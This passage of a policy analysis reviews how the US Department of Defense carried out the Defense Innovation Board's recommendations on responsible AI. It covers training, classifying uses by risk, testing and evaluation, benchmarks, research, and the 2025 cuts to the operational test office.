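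In his SpaceX speech, Hegseth complained of "committees and councils that coordinated but never decided" and abolished three innovation bodies. This is a fair criticism of many such groups, and it may well apply to the 2021 council. The Board had partly anticipated the problem by proposing to place the committee directly under the Deputy Secretary.

His own arrangements do give the Deputy Secretary a strong role. Under the 2026 strategy, the Deputy Secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering see monthly demonstrations of progress from seven leading AI projects. The CDAO also ranks a wider group of projects by “speed and impact.” This covers the Board's first task, overseeing the strategy, probably more closely than a committee would have. But the strategy assigns the second task to nobody, and the Barrier Removal Board, which has the clearest power over rules, exists to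 remove them.

### Training for all ranks (recommendation 4)

The Board asked every service, combatant command, defense agency and office under the Secretary to set up AI training suited to its own people. It wanted courses for everyone from junior enlisted members to senior leaders. These would start early in their careers and combine existing online material with teaching by experts. Training matters for responsibility because commanders, operators and legal advisers can't exercise judgment over a system they don't understand.

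The recommendation left nobody clearly in charge because it gave the job to everyone. A separate Defense Innovation Board paper, *Campaign for an AI Ready Force*, was better on this point. It proposed one official to oversee the AI workforce, a strategic plan like the one the Department already had for cyber personnel, and an education strategy for which the Secretary would hold each part of the Department accountable. The Board argued there that people and organization would be harder problems than technology.

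The same paper described what people should learn. Leaders, for example, should learn to tell a complicated but well-structured problem, where AI can help, from one that depends on social context and value judgments, where it may not. Training should also include ethics and risk management.

Congress had required an AI education strategy, and the Department published it in September 2020, within a year of the Board's report. The strategy sorted personnel into six groups by what they do with AI, including leaders who set policy, specialists who build systems and ordinary employees who use them. As written, it was close to what the Board had asked for.

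The workforce plan went less well. The Board had wanted a baseline of the Department's AI workforce, reasoning that the Department could not close gaps in skills without knowing where they were. Four years later, in December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department had not formally defined or identified that workforce. The Department therefore could not properly assess its AI workforce or forecast its needs. It may have had the experts that CNAS had considered necessary, but it could not reliably count them.

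Since then, the number of people who need training has grown. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the Department was making Google's Gemini available to about three million users, with xAI's Grok to follow. The Board's paper included a workforce model, developed with the National Security Commission on AI, in which end users would need only “normal systems training.” That was reasonable for a program that predicts when an engine part will wear out, but it's less clearly enough for chatbots, which can give a fluent but false answer to almost any question.

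The 2026 strategy called for a plan on AI hiring and "talent development" from each part of the Department within 60 days, but dealt mainly with recruiting technical staff. The June memorandum did more for ordinary users by giving the Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop a curriculum on using AI according to the rules, including AI's limitations. That deadline fell in early October, and it is unclear whether they met it.

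### Sorting uses by risk (recommendation 9)

The Board asked the JAIC to classify the Department's uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risks. The Department would then adopt mature technology quickly where little could go wrong, and examine uses more closely where the technology was less mature or a failure would do more damage. The Board thought that treating all uses alike would be wasteful and dangerous. It suggested that a system that puts nobody's life, well-being or property at risk may need no assurance.

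The Board did not draw up the classification itself, but its reasoning suggests how three common uses would fare:

| Use | Maturity | What could go wrong | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting when equipment needs repair | Proven in industry | Wasted repairs or a missed fault | Quick adoption, with normal inspections as a backstop |
| Helping to choose people for promotion | Familiar techniques, but unreliable historical data | Unfair careers and lawsuits | More scrutiny, although nobody is in physical danger |
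| Recognizing targets | Less mature in combat, where enemies hide and deceive | Deaths of civilians or friendly troops | The most scrutiny |

Promotion software shows why the Board listed ethical and legal risks separately from safety. A scale based only on physical danger would miss those risks and rank it alongside the repair software.

The Board's own workforce paper shows a weak point in the scale, too. It grouped intelligence and surveillance with disaster relief and predictive maintenance as sensible early projects, because a failure was much less likely to be deadly than in combat. But an analyst may pass an AI-labeled image to someone choosing targets, and then a labeling error can kill people. A useful classification therefore has to track how people use the output, which may change after the Department has approved the system.

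The Department's main response was a Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO released in November 2023. It takes a project team through questions about risk and alignment with the principles, and includes a separate guide to risk. This is probably more useful to an engineer than a list of categories. But the toolkit is voluntary, and teams use it to assess one project at a time, whereas the Board wanted a map of the whole Department that would show leaders where to speed up and where to slow down.

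The closest match came in October 2024, when the Biden White House issued a framework alongside its National Security Memorandum 25. The framework prohibited some uses of AI, required extra safeguards for a list of “high-impact” uses, and had a separate list for decisions about federal personnel, including promotions. In June 2026 the White House rescinded the memorandum “and associated guidance”, which presumably includes the framework. Nguyen and Horowitz describe the 2026 memorandum as revoking certain Biden-era restrictions.

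A version of the scale may return, because the 2026 memorandum also called for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. That policy is to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other government systems, which single out high-impact uses. The memorandum separately ordered a joint strategy for AI risk management, but this is mostly about protecting systems from attack and failure.

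Hegseth's strategy has no scale for ranking projects by risk. Its seven leading projects range from office software to AI agents for "kill chain execution," the steps from finding a target to striking it, yet all have the same monthly reporting and the same six-month deadline for a first demonstration. The strategy's claim that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment is plausible for the office software but needs further argument for the kill chain. The only argument it gives is the general one that military AI is a race.

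### Checking implementation, and talking about it (recommendations 10 and 12)

The Board wanted the JAIC to assess how well the Department was implementing the principles, as part of a governance review that Congress had already required in the 2019 authorization act. But the JAIC also built AI systems and coordinated the implementation, so it would partly have been reviewing its own work, and the Board did not suggest an outside reviewer.

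In 2021, Hicks gave the JAIC's director a similar job, to “develop, assess, and report on” responsible AI across the Department. It is unclear whether any report became public. Without a public report, outsiders can see which policies the Department issued, but not how many projects followed them or whether any project changed as a result.

CNAS had put strong leadership from the JAIC first among the things the principles would need, but the JAIC lasted little more than two years after the Department adopted them. In 2022 the Department merged it with other data and software offices to form the CDAO, which at first reported to the Deputy Secretary. In 2025 the Department moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO inherited the JAIC's work on the principles and produced the toolkit. But the 2026 strategy told the CDAO to act as a “Wartime CDAO” and to measure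 speed of deployment, usage and effect on missions. These don't measure whether a system is traceable or treats people equitably.

The last of the six recommendations was for the JAIC to hold an annual conference on AI safety, security and robustness, with a wide range of people from inside and outside the Department. The Board recommended this because AI was changing quickly.

No annual conference of this kind appears to have followed. The closest event was probably the Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Forum in Washington in October 2024, where Hicks spoke by video about the Department's record on AI and autonomous systems. The June 2026 memorandum calls for joint exercises with private companies in which teams attack AI systems to find weaknesses. These could improve security, but they are for willing companies and have no obvious place for the critics and academics the Board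 wanted to include.

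## What did it recommend on testing and research, and what was done?

Six of the Board's recommendations concern testing and research. Most follow from two of its principles, "reliable" and "traceable," which mean little unless the Department can measure how a system behaves and find out how its makers built it. The Board thought the Department's decades of experience testing ships, aircraft and ordinary software were a good foundation, but that the usual methods would not be enough for some kinds of AI.

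### Why ordinary testing falls short

Test and evaluation (T&E) means measuring a system against its requirements and judging the results. It is closely tied to verification and validation (V&V). According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), verification checks that a system meets its requirements, while validation checks that it performs as intended. For example, a program that finds tanks in photographs could pass verification by finding 95 percent of the tanks in an agreed set of pictures, but fail validation because it misses tanks that real crews hide under nets.

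The “reliable” principle requires testing throughout a system's life within its domain of use, meaning the tasks and conditions it is intended for. This is hard if the system keeps learning after delivery, because it gradually becomes different from the one testers approved. The Defense Innovation Board thought such a system would have to be verified on board, while running, and that this could affect weapons reviews. Freezing the system before delivery helps, but updating it later with new data creates a new model, which may have new errors.

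Continual learning may be less of a problem than the Board's emphasis on it suggests. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that most current models do not learn by themselves in the field. But even a fixed model receives noisy data from real sensors, and researchers don't understand well how it will fail on such data.

Some predictions also have no "ground truth," or known right answer, to check against. If a program predicts that an engine part will break next month and mechanics replace it, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

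Several AI systems working together are the hardest case to test. Testers can examine each system separately, but there are too many possible interactions to try them all, and the Board conceded that adequate testing “may in fact be impossible.” It suggested more simulation, simulated attacks and careful records of assumptions. These would help, but the Board did not say how much uncertainty the Department should accept before fielding such systems together.

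The "traceable" principle is partly meant to give testers the records they need. The Board recommended datasheets for datasets, which record who or what the data covers, when and how people collected and labeled it, and when to stop using it. It also wanted deployed systems to keep logs of who used them and for what purpose, since a model built for one task may fail at another. Nobody can trace all the data that a continually learning system takes in, so the Board suggested regularly testing such systems with hypothetical cases and keeping the results.

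### An image classifier on its way to the field

The Board described the Department's standard buying process in general terms and called its own account “grossly oversimplified.” As an illustration, suppose that a service wants software to spot missile launchers in drone video:

| Phase | What happens to the classifier | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material solution analysis | Officials define the need and compare alternatives, such as hiring more analysts | Planners work out what data and tests they will need |
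| Technology maturation and risk reduction | Companies build competing prototypes | Early trials show whether the requirements are achievable and testable |
| Engineering and manufacturing development | The chosen company builds the full system | Developmental tests compare it with its specifications; early operational tests begin |
| Production and deployment | A few units receive it, and others follow if it works | Operational tests put it in realistic conditions |
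| Operations and support | Units use it until the service retires it | Under the “reliable” principle, testing continues |

Developmental testing corresponds roughly to verification, and operational testing to validation. A developmental test of the classifier might run it on thousands of labeled images in a laboratory, while an operational test might have an ordinary drone crew use it to search a range full of decoys and smoke.

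Internet companies often use live A/B tests instead, giving some customers a new model and others the old one, then comparing the results. This is fine for film recommendations, because a customer who gets a bad one can pick another film. But MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that assessed AI testing for the Board, ruled out the method for combat systems because it would expose troops to unnecessary risk. Some crews would rely on an unproven classifier to find the launchers aiming at them.

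### How many trials are enough?

Showing that a system meets a reliability requirement can take thousands of trials, as a simple calculation that is not in the supporting document illustrates. Suppose testers want 95 percent confidence that the classifier misses fewer than 1 launcher in 1,000. If it missed exactly 1 in 1,000, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a miss would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 trials. The testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a miss, or about 4,700 if they allow one miss.

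The trials also have to be independent, and a thousand frames of the same launcher are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The result holds only for conditions like those tested, so 3,000 successes in the desert are weak evidence that the system will work in snow. If developers retrain the model, the testers must repeat the trials or show that the old results still apply.

Simulation can supply many more trials, and MITRE thought the Department would need better simulations because live testing cannot cover every unusual case. But how much testers can learn from simulated trials depends on how realistic the simulation is.

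### What MITRE found

MITRE concluded that the Department was not yet equipped to test AI on a large scale and lacked tools for validating models. Most work on test tools was for image recognition and AI assistants, and many other projects had few tools or none. There was also little early research, and no organization under the Secretary seemed to have a program for the basic science of testing AI.

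MITRE also described a "valley of death" between prototype and fielding. The Department rates the maturity of technologies from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (systems proven in operation). Many projects reached level 6, a prototype demonstrated in relevant conditions, but struggled to get through the buying process.

It made three recommendations:

- Sign formal agreements that give specific organizations responsibility for developing test tools, from basic research to fielding.
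- Spend more on the early science of testing, including datasets with known right answers for military problems.
- Use commercial infrastructure and practices where they fit, with common data standards.

These are more useful than the Board's own recommendation on testing, which names a lead office and calls for the Department to improve its procedures but does not identify the gaps. But they come at the end of an appendix, where few readers are likely to have noticed them.

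### Research on AI itself (recommendations 3, 6 and 11)

The Board wanted the Department's research office and the services' laboratories to help turn AI engineering into a mature discipline by building on existing engineering practice, working more with outside researchers and creating opportunities for people early in their careers. The National Academies later supported the idea of building on existing practice, finding that the basic systems engineering principles behind earlier Air Force equipment apply equally to AI. But they listed major differences, such as AI's dependence on data and its vulnerability to attacks on the model.

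The Board also recommended research on reproducibility, a problem across the field. For example, training twice on the same data can produce different models. The Board expected this research to help with the "black box" problem, where people often cannot tell how a system reached its conclusion. This seems optimistic, because a laboratory can reproduce a model's behavior exactly without understanding it. Reproducibility has a more practical benefit for testers, who can't rely on earlier results if retraining changes a model unpredictably.

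In Recommendation 11, the Board proposed a Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, a type of research grant, on AI safety, security and robustness, as the start of continuous basic research. Related work included the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), on testing AI and systems that continuously evolve. But the Department's operational test office sponsored that project, which covered a narrower subject than the basic research the Board had in mind.

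### Research on deterrence (recommendation 5)

The Board asked the Department's policy office and its Office of Net Assessment, an internal think tank for long-term strategy, to study how AI changes competition and deterrence. The topics included escalation, dangerous proliferation and mutually beneficial commitments between countries.

In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts canceled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025). The official statement, which Small Wars Journal (2025) reprinted, promised a plan to rebuild the office around the Department's priorities. Yang (2025) warned in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the closure made miscalculation and escalation more likely, which were among the dangers the Board had wanted the office to study.

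It is unclear whether the Department restored the office. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Office of Net Assessment* describes it as restored with a smaller budget. But the Department of Defense's (2026) June list of senior officials puts Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions." The official list is the better source, although it might not show an office rebuilt in another form.

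### Benchmarks (recommendation 7)

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems. The Board asked the research office to explore how to design benchmarks for AI, including comparisons with human performance. A score is hard to interpret without such a comparison. For example, a classifier that misses 10 percent of launchers may be an improvement if analysts miss 20 percent.

Still, even with a better average, the classifier may make mistakes that no analyst would. People and machines also usually work together, and their combined performance can be worse than their separate scores suggest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a program in which test pilots could override an autonomous air-combat system. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, a problem that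 a benchmark of the software alone would not have revealed.

The National Academies called it a "fundamental and persistent challenge" to decide which requirements AI should meet, both as a separate model and as part of a larger system. Users need to help choose these requirements, because developers may choose ones that are easy to measure but matter little in the field.

In February 2024 the Department and the company Scale AI began a pilot to evaluate models for defense. This arguably followed the Board's advice, which was only to "explore" benchmarks. But the Federation of American Scientists memo, whose proposals date from Hegseth's time as Secretary, found that the Department still lacked standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. It proposed a central collection of military benchmarks, tests before the Department awards contracts, and repeated tests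 after delivery. It is unclear whether the Department has adopted common benchmarks since.

### New rules for testing (recommendation 8)

The Board recommended that the office for developmental testing lead in adapting the Department's test procedures to AI. It wanted those procedures to follow its earlier advice on software, which favored modern tools and automated testing.

Progress was slow at first. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force still tested AI largely with ad hoc methods. The service had no service-wide group of AI experts, and nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had enough authority to fix the problem. The committee also found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI, because developers keep changing the software after units start using it. The Department's buying process, which assumes distinct phases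 in sequence, therefore fits AI poorly.

A year later, the Defense Science Board showed that the difficulty of testing depends on how quickly a system has to change. Software that recognizes major combat vehicles needs few updates, and existing test methods are generally adequate for it. Equipment for countering roadside bombs may need updates within days or hours, so most of the testing has to be automated, with a person reviewing the results. An electronic warfare system may have to adapt faster than people can react, so testers need to check limits on its inputs and outputs beforehand, and the system should warn operators when it receives unfamiliar data.

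The classifier for missile launchers would probably belong in the same group as the combat vehicles, at least until the enemy changed its camouflage. This suggests that the Board was right about the limits of traditional testing, but that those limits matter much more for some systems than for others.

The most important new rules came in December 2024, with the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) on operational testing of AI. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, so that developers can't tune a system to the test. The data must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. The manual also makes the five ethical principles part of judging whether a system is effective and suitable for use.

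But the manual, as issued, excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, until test methods for them mature. It was reasonable not to impose immature methods, yet just over a year later the Department was rolling out chatbots on a large scale.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in February 2025, and its guidebook for autonomous systems (2025) is dated September. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Department information center, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how. The Department had carried out much of recommendation 8 on paper within six years.

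### Fewer people to oversee the tests

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had written the manual, limiting it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). The office previously had 126 civilian positions, according to a letter from congressional critics of the cuts that Senator Warren's office (2026) published.

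A Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO they had to cover more programs, sometimes in fields they did not know well. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, although GAO noted that several factors contributed. Staff also worried that the services could use a faster buying route to avoid some tests. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on that route, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

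These findings cover weapons in general, but AI is probably affected more than most because it needs frequent retesting, good data and specialists who understand it. The public can also see less of the results. By the end of July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to the same letter.

### Faster fielding or independent testing?

Hegseth argued that the office had redundant and nonessential functions that slowed the delivery of good weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The concern about speed is legitimate, because even a perfectly tested jammer is useless if the enemy has since changed frequencies. The National Academies also warned that treating AI requirements like hardware requirements would cause unnecessary delays.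 CNAS (2025) pointed out that a failed test of an uncrewed vehicle poses a different risk to human life than a failed test of a crewed one, so the Department could adjust its safety rules.

But these are mostly arguments for changing how testing is done, not for reducing independent oversight. A service that has spent years on a weapon has an interest in good results. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* points out that a weapon can meet its technical specifications without being useful in combat. Continuous automated testing could speed up the process, but somebody still has to choose realistic tests, withhold the test data from developers and interpret the results.

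The case for the cuts therefore depends largely on whether the eliminated work was redundant. Congress required a report on how the reorganization affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and had still not submitted it by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress also required the Department to request enough money for the office to do its job.

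The main danger that staff described to GAO was that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. A classifier that fails in snow can still be useful if users know about the problem, because they can rely on analysts in winter. If nobody has found the problem, a commander may trust the classifier in snow.
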